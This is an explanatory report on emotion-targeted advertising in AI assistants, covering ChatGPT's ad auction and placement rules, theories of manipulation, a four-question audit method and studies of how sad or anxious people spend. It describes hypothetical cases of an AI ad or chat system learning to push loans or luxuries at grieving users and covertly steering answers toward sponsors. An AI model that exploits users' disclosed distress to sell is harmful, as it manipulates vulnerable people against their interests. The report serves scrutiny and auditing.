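# Detecting emotionally targeted selling in AI assistants that carry advertising

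## How do advertisements reach people inside AI assistants?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. It carried no ads for its first three years, and OpenAI began testing them on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports that by 21 October the programme covered 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using the assistant each week.

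Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. These figures are shares of people across all such tools, so they don't show how often advertisements appear in distressed conversations. But they make it likely that an assistant with a billion users has a great many upset users on any given day.

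Affect-targeted persuasion means choosing the timing, content or wording of a sales message because of the emotional state a person is in or has disclosed. "Affect" is the psychologists' word for emotion. A mattress ad shown to an anxious person because they asked about mattresses is ordinary advertising, but the same ad is affect-targeted if it appears because they wrote "I feel so anxious that I can't sleep". A statement like that, which reveals an emotional state or a hardship, is called a disclosure.

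### Three routes for a sales message

The most visible route is the ad unit, a labelled advertisement separate from the assistant's own answer. Software selects it, usually by auction. A user's disclosure could affect whether an ad appears, which advertiser wins, or which of that advertiser's messages the user reads. Because the ad is labelled, an outsider can at least see and count it.

A company can also sell places in a list of recommendations. For example, someone asks for help choosing a pram, and the assistant lists six, including two whose makers paid to be there. A label may mark the paid entries, but they share the list's format and still read somewhat like advice. The user's emotions could influence the order of the items, or the assistant could favour more expensive ones when the user sounds worried.

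Advertising can also appear in the assistant's answer itself. The business that deploys an assistant, its operator, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. If the operator uses it to tell the model to favour the premium plan, the model promotes that plan in the same voice it uses to help, and it can draw on anything the user has just said. This route is the hardest to audit from outside because nothing on the screen marks where advice ends and selling begins.

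OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses only the labelled unit. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the model's replies. By default the chat model has no access to the ad below its answer, so a user who wants to discuss the ad has to share it with the model first. Some product ads do look like a list. OpenAI's guide for advertisers describes a carousel of several items, all from one advertiser's catalogue, that stays within the ad.

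A newer format is closer to a sales conversation. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how a person who has clicked an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the business's website. The conversation is labelled and kept separate from the one the user began in ChatGPT, so the user knows who is paying. Unlike a fixed headline, the agent can respond in real time to what the user discloses. The format has clear commercial appeal. eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that Smartly, an advertising technology firm, runs a similar click-to-chat format for clients on Meta's platforms and says it drives five times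 more sales than Meta's basic ads, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026. Digiday noted that the company was already hinting at experiences that would go beyond static messages and links. The first test covered only logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which the company kept updating, records pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, announced in March, and launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. In May, a self-service Ads Manager opened the programme to small firms. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that 31 European countries would follow within a week. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to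 OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

People on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, see ads. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans do not, and OpenAI also withholds ads from accounts that it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update the assistant's memory, carry no ads either. Free users can switch ads off, but they then have a lower message limit and lose some tools, such as image generation. People who are short of money are presumably over-represented among those who see ads, because the more expensive plans have none.

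The ad system uses the conversation to select ads. It runs alongside the system that writes the reply, so a delay in ad selection does not hold up the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two steps that produce candidate ads. In one, software turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. In the other, a language model trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model follows the user's intent over several turns.

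Older search-ad systems matched words in a query, and a word like "mattress" is the same whoever types it. A language model that reads several turns of conversation to work out what a person wants also takes in signs of the person's mood. None of OpenAI's descriptions lists emotional state as a signal for picking ads, but mood could still influence which ads are picked without being added as a separate signal.

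Advertisers provide the material used in matching: a title, a description, an image, a landing page and, optionally, context hints, which are short phrases about what they offer, whom it helps or when it may be useful. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K". Hints inform relevance but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in particular conversations or reach particular audiences. Because hints are free text, an advertiser could also use one to describe a time when someone is feeling low. Outsiders would have to test how the system treats such a hint.

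An ad's wording can also vary with the conversation. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) tells advertisers to submit many ads for each offering, each with a different angle, so that the system can find more conversations where one of them fits. A mattress seller might write one message about price, another about back pain and a third about restful nights. Which message a user sees then depends on how well it matches their conversation. In September OpenAI also introduced a feature that adjusts the wording of an ad to the context of the conversation, as 최 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* for the Korean outlet iNews24.

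### Whether old conversations count

According to OpenAI's own pages, ChatGPT's ad system may draw on past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier behaviour towards ads if ads personalisation is switched on. OpenAI dates this to February 2026. With personalisation off, the system uses only the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. Pogorelec (2026) gives a different account in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, writing on 31 August that memories from earlier chats play no part, "at least not yet".

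The two accounts probably describe different places. Pogorelec's article appeared just as the European launch began, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland. They were still unavailable there in late October, when OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* told advertisers to avoid uploading customer lists for campaigns in those places until that changed. Past chats and memories can therefore inform ads in most countries, depending on the user's settings, but do not in the EEA or Switzerland.

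An auditor therefore has to look beyond a single conversation. A person might write about a divorce in March and ask for holiday ideas in May. If the memory of the divorce helps to pick the ad in May, an auditor who checks only the May conversation would find nothing odd. Users can open a settings page that lists the ads they have seen and the topics behind them, and each ad has an "About this ad" option. Researchers can record both, though the explanations come from the company under study.

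### The auction and the bill

When several ads are eligible, a relevance-weighted, second-price auction decides between them, according to the advertisers' guide, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. In a second-price auction the winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. "Relevance-weighted" means that a well-matched ad can defeat a higher bid. OpenAI does not publish its formula. The usual form in online advertising multiplies the two:

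score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

This example compares two versions of a user's question about how to choose a mattress. In the second, the user adds that worry has been keeping them awake. The bid sizes follow OpenAI's advice to start at $3 to $5 a click, and the other figures below are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance, plain question | Score | Relevance, worry mentioned | Score |
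|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress maker | $4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Relaxation app | $3.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Bedding shop | $5.00 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

After the plain question, the mattress maker wins and pays 1.80 ÷ 0.50, or $3.60, for a click. The bedding shop comes last despite bidding the most. Once the user mentions worry, the relaxation app wins and pays 2.00 ÷ 0.90, or about $2.22. No advertiser in this example asked to reach anxious people, and none changed its bid. The ad changed because the user's remark changed the relevance score. Some readers will see this as a helpful match and others as an intrusion.

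Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. Campaigns that aim for conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, are also billed by view or by click. In these campaigns, the advertiser sets a maximum bid per conversion, and the system uses the predicted likelihood of a conversion to set each bid, as OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains. For example, if a seller would pay up to $40 for a sale and one click in twenty is predicted to lead to a purchase, a natural bid is $2 per click. If the prediction is one in ten, the bid doubles to $4.

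To make such predictions, OpenAI needs to know who bought something. Advertisers put tracking code on their websites and checkout pages that reports purchases to OpenAI. The system uses these reports to work out whom to show an ad, and where, so that it leads to a sale, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. By the end of August, most campaigns already paid per click or aimed at outcomes.

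Persuasion that targets emotions could arise without anyone intending it, most plausibly through the conversion model, which predicts sales. If worried people buy certain things more readily, and signs of worry reach the model, it will learn to predict more sales in those conversations and bid higher in them. Both conditions are uncertain. OpenAI has not published the inputs to its conversion model, and whether distressed people buy more readily is an empirical question with its own research literature. But an auditor who looked only for an instruction to target sad people could miss this mechanism.

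### Where OpenAI says ads may not appear

The main barrier between a disclosure and an ad is OpenAI's placement policy. The version of 20 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), separates conversations that could embarrass an advertiser, such as those about weapons or graphic violence, from "sensitive user contexts", where an ad could feel intrusive to the person. The policy names three of these contexts:

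- **Emotional dependence.** Unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT itself, including exclusive attachment to it or the displacement of human support.
- **Mental and personal health.** A sensitive health condition of the user, a family member or a close friend, or significant mental health distress in a specific person.
- **Personal vulnerability.** A real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability. The examples include grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship.

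A suicide or self-harm crisis also rules out ads, though the policy files it under the contexts that are unsafe for brands.

On paper, the safeguards cover most of what a worried observer would want, in some detail, but the threshold is a problem. Eligibility depends on the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central to the discussion, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. The safeguards include a qualification: "A passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible." Someone who writes three paragraphs about a bereavement should therefore see no ads, but someone who asks for a weekend recipe and mentions that cooking helps since the funeral may see one. The requirements that distress be "significant" and hardship "serious" leave similar room for ads.

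A rule like this is reasonable because people often mention tiredness, stress and tight budgets, and a filter that reacted to every such remark would remove ads from much of ordinary conversation, often with no benefit to anyone. But emotionally targeted persuasion could still occur within the policy when someone discussing a purchase mentions an emotion only briefly, as in the mattress example. An audit that tested only open crises would miss these conversations and cover only the cases OpenAI has most reason to handle correctly.

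OpenAI's shorter statements sound firmer than its policy. On its help page for users, OpenAI answers "No" to whether ads will appear in sensitive chats, and gives personal health and mental health as examples. That answer is consistent with the policy only if "sensitive" on the help page has the meaning defined in the policy. The difference could matter legally, because a company may be held responsible for what it told consumers.

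OpenAI has loosened its rules on regulated subjects since the launch. In its original post in February, it ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. The changelog of the *Ad policies* lists the later changes. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but kept the bar on sensitive conversations. In July, it revised the sections on health and financial advertisers to specify eligible categories and markets, and in August it allowed ads for legal services in the United States. OpenAI describes the November version in the changelog as a clarification of existing placement rules.

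American advertisers can now get case-by-case approval to advertise health insurance, dental services, medical tests, dietary supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Licensed lawyers may advertise immigration and personal injury services. OpenAI still refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and debt assistance, and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions".

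The policy allows lenders to advertise personal loans but bars ads from conversations about serious financial hardship, so much depends on how a conversation is classified. A user who asks how to combine two credit card balances, and adds that money is a bit tight this month, could be classified either way. Automated systems make most such decisions. OpenAI is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check ad placements for brands, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These firms judge whether a placement suits the advertiser, which only partly overlaps with the user's interest. Evidence on how often ads appear in practice has to come from audits with simulated accounts.

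### Other companies' assistants

In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. An ad may therefore appear in a feed hours after the remark that prompted it. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations on topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation for this purpose. The announcement's list of protected topics did not explicitly name sadness, loneliness or money trouble.

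Google has concentrated on search, where it places ads in and around its AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, and in the conversational AI Mode. Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant, then called Bing Chat, since 2023. Amazon sells sponsored placements in its store's shopping assistant, Rufus, which come closest to the paid place in a list of recommendations. A deal with OpenAI in September 2026 also opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's assistant, Grok. Depending on how xAI labels these suggestions, that could bring paid placement into the answer itself.

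Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. That commitment covers Anthropic's own product, but other businesses build assistants on the models that Anthropic and its rivals sell, and each business writes its own system prompt.

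## When does a well-timed sales message exploit emotion?

A relaxation app that wins an auction because a user mentioned worry could be a useful find or an intrusion, and an auditor needs some principle for telling which. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, and a single case helps to compare them. A woman tells an assistant that her mother died on Sunday, that she can't think straight, and that she has a funeral to arrange. With the reply she sees one of three messages:

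- (a) a local florist that makes funeral wreaths
- (b) a luxury holiday, with the words "you deserve it"
- (c) a payday loan, which is a small, expensive loan that falls due within weeks

OpenAI's placement policy should keep all three ads out of a conversation centred on a bereavement, but it applies only to OpenAI, and a passing mention of the death might not trigger it. Most people would probably accept the florist, dislike the holiday and object to the loan. It is harder to explain why in terms that an outsider can check.

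### Feeling, pressure and trickery

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum review three older theories of manipulation. One holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The holiday example fits this theory, since "you deserve it" has no bearing on whether the hotel is any good. But a florist's photograph of white lilies also appeals to feeling, while the loan ad may contain only an amount, an interest rate and a repayment date. The theory would then wrongly count the photograph as manipulative and the loan ad as acceptable.

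According to another theory, manipulation is pressure that makes refusing worse for someone, but not so much worse that they are forced to accept. A countdown clock on the loan offer might count as such pressure. Without the clock, the pressure on the woman comes from the funeral bill, and the lender only takes advantage of it.

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential theory is that manipulation is trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks they should be. A loan ad that stirred up more panic than a funeral bill justified would fit. An auditor could look for such excess emotion, but the theory depends on what the manipulator thinks, and a bidding algorithm has no beliefs about how much panic is justified.

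### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues propose that manipulation is hidden influence, in which someone intentionally steers another person's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. In a longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that influence, like deception, counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, which outsiders can seldom establish. They therefore judge the practice rather than its success, looking for influence that is hidden, exploits a vulnerability and targets a particular person, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary.

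Their clearest example is a leaked 2017 Facebook document that reportedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". They argue that aiming ads at those moments would undoubtedly be manipulative. Facebook denied doing so.

The florist's ad passes this test, because anyone can work out why an ad for wreaths follows a question about a funeral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague, since it leaves unclear whether a cigarette warning must also explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence is open enough if people's ordinary assumptions about it are correct. The holiday ad fails if the system chose it because bereaved people book impulsively, since the woman would have no reason to suspect that. A loan ad aimed at her distress also fails. Both would still fail if they were labelled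 as ads, because a label shows that someone paid but not why the ad appeared at that moment.

The theory that manipulation must be covert has trouble with sellers who openly exploit emotion. Its defenders hold that friends who parade martinis in front of someone trying not to drink aren't manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. By that reasoning, a loan ad that read "Grieving and short of cash?" would be less manipulative than a discreet one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The newer *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which would exclude a labelled ad because its objective is visible.

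### Divergent interests

In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo starts from the seller's incentives. Marketers used to exploit weaknesses that most people share, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10, but software now lets them look for the weaknesses of one person. Calo contrasts relevance, which matches a product to a person, with persuasion profiling, which matches the sales pitch to the person. A seller can describe the same toothpaste as "best selling" to someone who follows the crowd and as available "while supplies last" to someone who fears missing out.

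On this view, anyone can be briefly vulnerable. Calo imagines a man who records a parent's death on a social network and later sees ads with a heart-wrenching father-and-son theme. Because much personalisation is harmless, Calo would have regulators step in only where firms personalise systematically and their interests clearly diverge from the customer's.

The woman and the florist both want the right flowers on the right day, but only the florist wants a high price. Calo gives the example of a firm that charges more for flowers because the buyer has just fought with her spouse. A florist who charged the newly bereaved more for a wreath would be exploiting grief, even though flowers are the most innocent of the three products. A lender that earns from late fees gains when the woman misjudges what she can repay. The holiday is harder to judge, since a rest might do her good.

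Susser and colleagues think Calo's test of divergent interests misses the deeper harm, which is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. In their view, friends who secretly steer someone towards a healthier decision still manipulate that person. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous and that any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. Calo's test is easier for outside auditors to apply, because they can compare prices and loan terms but can't judge a person's autonomy from a screenshot.

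### Manipulation that nobody planned

An ad system might learn to show loans to grieving people even if nobody intended it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this possibility and discusses four marks of manipulation. The loan examples below are illustrations.

| Mark | Meaning | In the loan case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the system's reward in training | Loan sign-ups by bereaved users raise the reward | A system may not act on an incentive |
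| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves an objective | It changes its pitch when the old one stops working on grieving users | Researchers have no agreed test |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | She can't tell why the loan appeared now | People misjudge how systems work, and asking can prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the action | She would otherwise have paid in instalments | Nobody observes the alternative, and "better off" is contested |

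Susser and colleagues require that someone meant the influence to be hidden, so their definition excludes hidden influence that arises by accident in training, even if it harms bereaved users. Carroll and colleagues instead apply intent to the system's behaviour, and hold designers responsible either way. If intent were dropped altogether, a single chance pairing of grief and a loan offer would count as manipulation, though repeated tests can distinguish a pattern from an accident.

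### The defence, and the replies to it

Defenders of advertising can point out that it has always appealed to feeling, and that a good salesperson notices when a customer is upset. Calo replies that a salesperson reads one customer at a time and mass advertising treats everybody alike, whereas software can read millions of people individually. This ability is new, but its novelty doesn't show that using it is wrong. A website that adapts to poor eyesight also responds to people individually, which is why Calo adds the condition about interests. Vladeck's (2014) response to Calo accepts the core of the argument but suggests that some factors might reduce the risk and that regulators might already have more power than Calo allowed.

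A timely offer can also help. The woman needs flowers, and perhaps a cheap flight for her brother, and hiding every offer because she is upset treats her as unable to shop. Gross and van Kolfschooten's *Advertising to the distressed* gives less comfortable hypothetical examples, in which a person who confides insomnia later sees ads for expensive therapy apps and one who discusses body image sees ads for cosmetic procedures. Some users would welcome the app. In a workshop reported in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), four participants examined an imagined ad-funded chatbot and feared that people who disclosed a gambling problem would see casino promotions. Such an ad is harder to defend, and no change of wording would make it acceptable.

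Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the NAI, an advertising industry body, argues that subscriptions and business licences may not sustain broad, affordable access. People who can't afford a subscription would lose the most if access shrank. Goutbeek's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026) replies that ad funding also rewards companies for fostering emotional dependence and extracting intimate data, and proposes restricting ads on AI products used for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Snyder's funding argument is a good reason to have ads, but it supports timing them to grief only if access depends on the extra revenue, which Snyder doesn't claim. Snyder also recommends using the least specific signal needed to make an ad relevant.

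The best defence of such an ad may be that it is labelled. The woman can ignore an ad that is marked and set apart from the answer, and Snyder compares topic-matched ads with ordinary search advertising. This defence seems right for the florist's ad. It is weaker for a holiday or loan ad chosen because of her distress, since she doesn't know why she is seeing it and can't allow for that.

### A confidant who sells

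Critics also object more broadly to advertising in a relationship where people disclose things to get help and the assistant's follow-up questions draw out more. Gross and van Kolfschooten point out that therapists have professional duties that restrict how they use what they hear, while chatbots operate in a commercial system. Participants in the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues saw a "fundamental conflict of interest" in a system that offers support and sells advertising.

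Calo draws a comparison with American house sales. A buyer's agent learns what the buyer can afford but takes a share of a commission that grows with the price. Some jurisdictions therefore impose a duty of fair dealing. Telling the buyer about the commission would not remove the agent's reason to favour a more expensive house.

A label has the same limit, because it marks only the ad and the advice is also a concern. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that users cannot check whether a company has tuned answers to favour a product. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security) adds that dialogue can influence people more subtly than a search ad, because it addresses their own concerns. If the woman asked how to pay for the funeral and the answer focused on borrowing, she might see no label.

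OpenAI replies that it keeps ads separate from the model. If so, the loan ad below the model's reply doesn't affect how it consoles the woman. That would address the worry about biased answers, but outsiders have to trust the claim or test it, and the company still profits from the ad. Snyder concedes that users may treat a chatbot as a confidant, that phrases such as "emotionally reliant contexts" need clearer definitions, and that labelling alone doesn't settle how companies may use conversations. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement is about what a system does with what users tell it.

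### What an auditor can observe

Four questions turn these arguments into something an outsider can check:

1. Does the message change when only the emotion changes?
2. Does it use the emotion as a reason to buy?
3. Does it press for speed or discourage other advice?
4. Does it lead to an option that the assistant would not otherwise recommend?

To answer the first question, an auditor needs a matched control, which is the same message without the emotional disclosure. Here the control should still mention the death and the funeral, and leave out only "I can't think straight". If the florist appears both times, the funeral explains the ad. If the response changes, the disclosure made a difference, but not necessarily a bad one, since the system might have withheld an ad or suggested a bereavement charity.

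The second question concerns wording. "You deserve it after the week you've had" uses grief as a reason to buy. A push is a reply that steers the user towards the option the seller wants. It is an exploitative push if it uses what the user has disclosed as a reason or as pressure to accept. This definition covers the loan ad that exploits emotion openly, which the hidden-influence theory excludes.

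For the third, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists relevant tactics, including heightening a fear and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the adviser. "Don't trouble your family with this" would be a warning sign. Deadlines need to be checked, because a florist may really need the order by Thursday.

The fourth question is a proxy for divergent interests and harm, which are difficult to measure directly. An auditor can ask the same assistant, without the seller's instructions, how to pay for a funeral. If it suggests instalments and advises against payday loans, but the sponsored version recommends one, the seller's interest has probably taken priority over the user's. If the ad appears separately from the assistant's answer, the auditor can compare the ad with the assistant's own advice. A payday loan that appears both with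 and without the disclosure may still be a bad product to advertise, but its appearance isn't evidence of emotional targeting.

None of the four requires proof of intent. The first and fourth depend on comparisons, and the second and third depend on the wording and a check of any factual claim. For a message to count as affect-targeted persuasion, the emotion must have changed it, whether or not anyone planned that. An auditor needs evidence of intent only to claim that a company meant to exploit the woman's grief, and that evidence is more likely to be in the company's records than on her screen.

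## Do people buy differently when they are distressed, and what has neuromarketing shown?

An ad system that predicts sales can learn to favour sad or anxious users only if those users buy differently. Psychologists have been testing this since the early 2000s, mostly by making students sad in a laboratory and then offering them something cheap. Sad people in these experiments tend to pay somewhat more. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is less consistent. In some studies, low mood is associated with lower spending.

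### Sadness and prices

This line of research began with an experiment reported in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004). The 199 participants, most of them Carnegie Mellon students, each watched a film clip of about four minutes. The clip showed either a boy losing his mentor in *The Champ*, a man using a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw the sad or disgusting clip then wrote about how they would feel in that situation.

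In what looked like a separate study, half of the participants saw a set of highlighter pens and chose between the pens and cash, at 28 amounts from $0.50 to $14. The amount at which someone switches from pens to cash is their choice price, a measure of how much they want the pens. Participants received what they had chosen in one of the 28 choices, drawn at random, so they gained nothing by misstating their preferences. The other half already had the pens and chose between keeping and selling them.

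Sad participants set choice prices about 30% higher than those who had watched the neutral film about fish, while disgusted participants set lower ones. Sad owners were also willing to sell for less, which led the researchers to suggest that sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, by getting something new or getting rid of something old. No participant guessed that the film was meant to affect the prices. The comparison of sad and neutral choice prices included fewer than 70 people and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05).

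Sadness and disgust have opposite effects, so an audit that groups them as "negative emotion" could average the two to zero and miss both.

In the 2004 experiment, people gave up cash they had not yet received, whereas the 33 people in *Misery is not Miserly* (Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, 2008) could spend money they already had. Each received $10 for taking part and could use some of it to buy an insulated water bottle. Those who had watched *The Champ* were willing to pay $2.11 on average, compared with $0.56 for those who had watched a nature film.

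That is nearly four times as much, though from a very low base. Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. Here d was 1.41, very large for psychology. With only 31 people analyzed, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.2, so the study is better evidence that an effect existed than of its size.

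The effect also depended on how much people wrote about themselves. Before the sale, the sad group described how a loss like the boy's would affect them, and the neutral group described their daily activities. Two coders counted the words "I", "me", "my" and "myself". Among people who used few of these words, sadness made no detectable difference to the price. The researchers did not assign this self-focus at random, so the count may partly reflect how strongly the film had moved someone. The finding is still suggestive, because a person who tells an assistant what a break-up has done to them is doing almost the same writing task.

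Ten years later Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the choice-price test with 111 students, using a clip from *Steel Magnolias* and another water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 and the others at $5.35, an effect size of d = 0.40. The researchers had given half of each group buttered popcorn and a drink, expecting the treat to reduce the wish to acquire something, but it made no difference.

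Pooling this result with the one from 2004 gave a d of 0.43, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.77. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen sad person would name a higher price than a randomly chosen neutral person about 62% of the time. However, the pool contains only two studies, which share an author, and the result was not significant under a more conservative calculation (p = .07). Garg and colleagues call for larger replications, ideally across several laboratories and with people other than North American undergraduates.

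### Does shopping help, and do happy people spend more?

Rick, Pereira and Burson (2014), in *The benefits of retail therapy*, tested whether buying relieves sadness, which would give sad people a reason to buy. Their work is often mistaken for evidence that sadness raises spending. In the first of three experiments, 100 adults watched the clip from *The Champ*. Half then filled an imaginary shopping cart with four of 12 products, while the others picked the four that would be most useful for travel. Afterwards, on a 100-point scale, the shoppers were 2.9 points sadder than at the start, and the others were 8.1 points sadder.

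The second experiment, with 147 students, used real goods worth $5. Everyone received the option they preferred, but some believed a computer had picked it. Sadness faded more among those who believed they had chosen it themselves. This belief had no such effect on people whom the researchers had made angry. In a third experiment, which involved no shopping, the researchers asked 301 students to recall a time when they had high or low control over their surroundings.

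Rick and colleagues conclude that making choices restores a sense of control, which sadness takes away. Their analysis of the second experiment pooled people who bought something with people who took $1 in cash instead, so it doesn't show that spending money itself helped. These experiments support the claim that making a choice helps a sad person feel better for a few minutes, but not the broader claim a seller might make, that a purchase will.

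Research in ordinary shops suggests, by contrast, that happier people spend more. Babin and Darden (1996), in *Good and bad shopping vibes*, asked people leaving a shop how happy they were and what they had bought. Spending was 12% higher for each extra point of happiness on a six-point scale, according to Swift, in *Shopping study challenges retail therapy theory*. Polman (2025), in *Do happy people shop more?*, gave more than 300 students $10 each to spend, save or add to over a week, and again the happier ones spent more.

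Polman also had a team rate the purchases, and the ratings may explain the apparent contradiction. Students tended to buy luxuries when happy and necessities when sad, and highlighters and water bottles are practical items. The study shows only a correlation because it did not manipulate the students' happiness. If the pattern holds, a "you deserve it" holiday ad for a bereaved woman reflects popular belief about shopping more than the data.

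### Anxiety, depression and lack of money

Research on anxiety and buying relies largely on questionnaires. Yu (2022), in *Effects of Negative Emotions and Cognitive Characteristics on Impulse Buying During COVID-19*, surveyed 734 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who reported more anxiety and depression also reported more impulse buying. Such a survey cannot show whether worry led to shopping, shopping led to worry, or a shortage of money led to both. The review *Emotion-linked shopping in digital media environments* finds the same weakness across most of the field. An advertiser or auditor would want to know whether a person buys more on days when they are more distressed than usual, but a one-time survey only compares different people.

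Reminders of death are the closest experimenters have come to inducing anxiety. *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain* combines 70 such studies and finds a small average effect on consumer responses, g = 0.21 (g is nearly the same measure as d). That average covers responses as varied as wanting money and products, preferring domestic goods and giving to charity. Many Labs 4, a replication project in 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic effect of thinking about death, which casts some doubt on the underlying literature. Fear also makes people judge risks more pessimistically, as Lerner and colleagues note from earlier experiments. A frightened person may therefore put off a large purchase but become keener on insurance.

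The largest data set on low mood suggests that it has little effect on everyday shopping. In *Depression and Shopping Behavior*, the economists Katherine Meckel and Bradley Shapiro linked American households' grocery purchases to their answers about health. The sample included more than 112,000 households observed between 2015 and 2019, according to Chicago Booth's *Could Depression Influence Grocery Choices?* Households where someone had depression spent about 5% less on groceries a year and about 40% more at convenience stores. The share of their baskets devoted to tobacco was 70% higher and the share devoted to alcohol was 20% lower, but they spent about the same on junk food as other households.

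Most of these differences disappeared once Meckel and Shapiro controlled for income, age and home ownership. Households also did not change their shopping from one year to the next when the depressed member got treatment. This is good evidence against a large, lasting effect of depression on grocery shopping. We can learn little from it about short-lived distress, because annual health questions cannot detect a mood that lasts an hour, and groceries are among the most habitual purchases.

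People in financial trouble spend less. *Households under Economic Change*, which followed more than 5,000 households for eight years, found that those who lost income bought fewer products and spent less in total. Advertisers of most goods would therefore have reason to avoid someone who has just mentioned losing a job. Lenders are an exception, because people borrow when they are short of cash.

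Sadness could add to that. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Li and Weber offered people a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one in three months. The typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the typical neutral participant to avoid the wait. Payday loan borrowers make a similar trade when they take cash today and repay more later, but the experiments did not test loans.

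Some people may also react much more strongly than the average. *Impulsivity and compulsivity in compulsive buying* reports an experiment in which compulsive buyers filled an online cart faster and spent more than a comparison group. Compulsive buying correlated with anxiety and depression across the sample, though the two groups did not differ significantly on either. A seller who could identify such people could profit from targeting them even if sadness did not make the average customer spend more.

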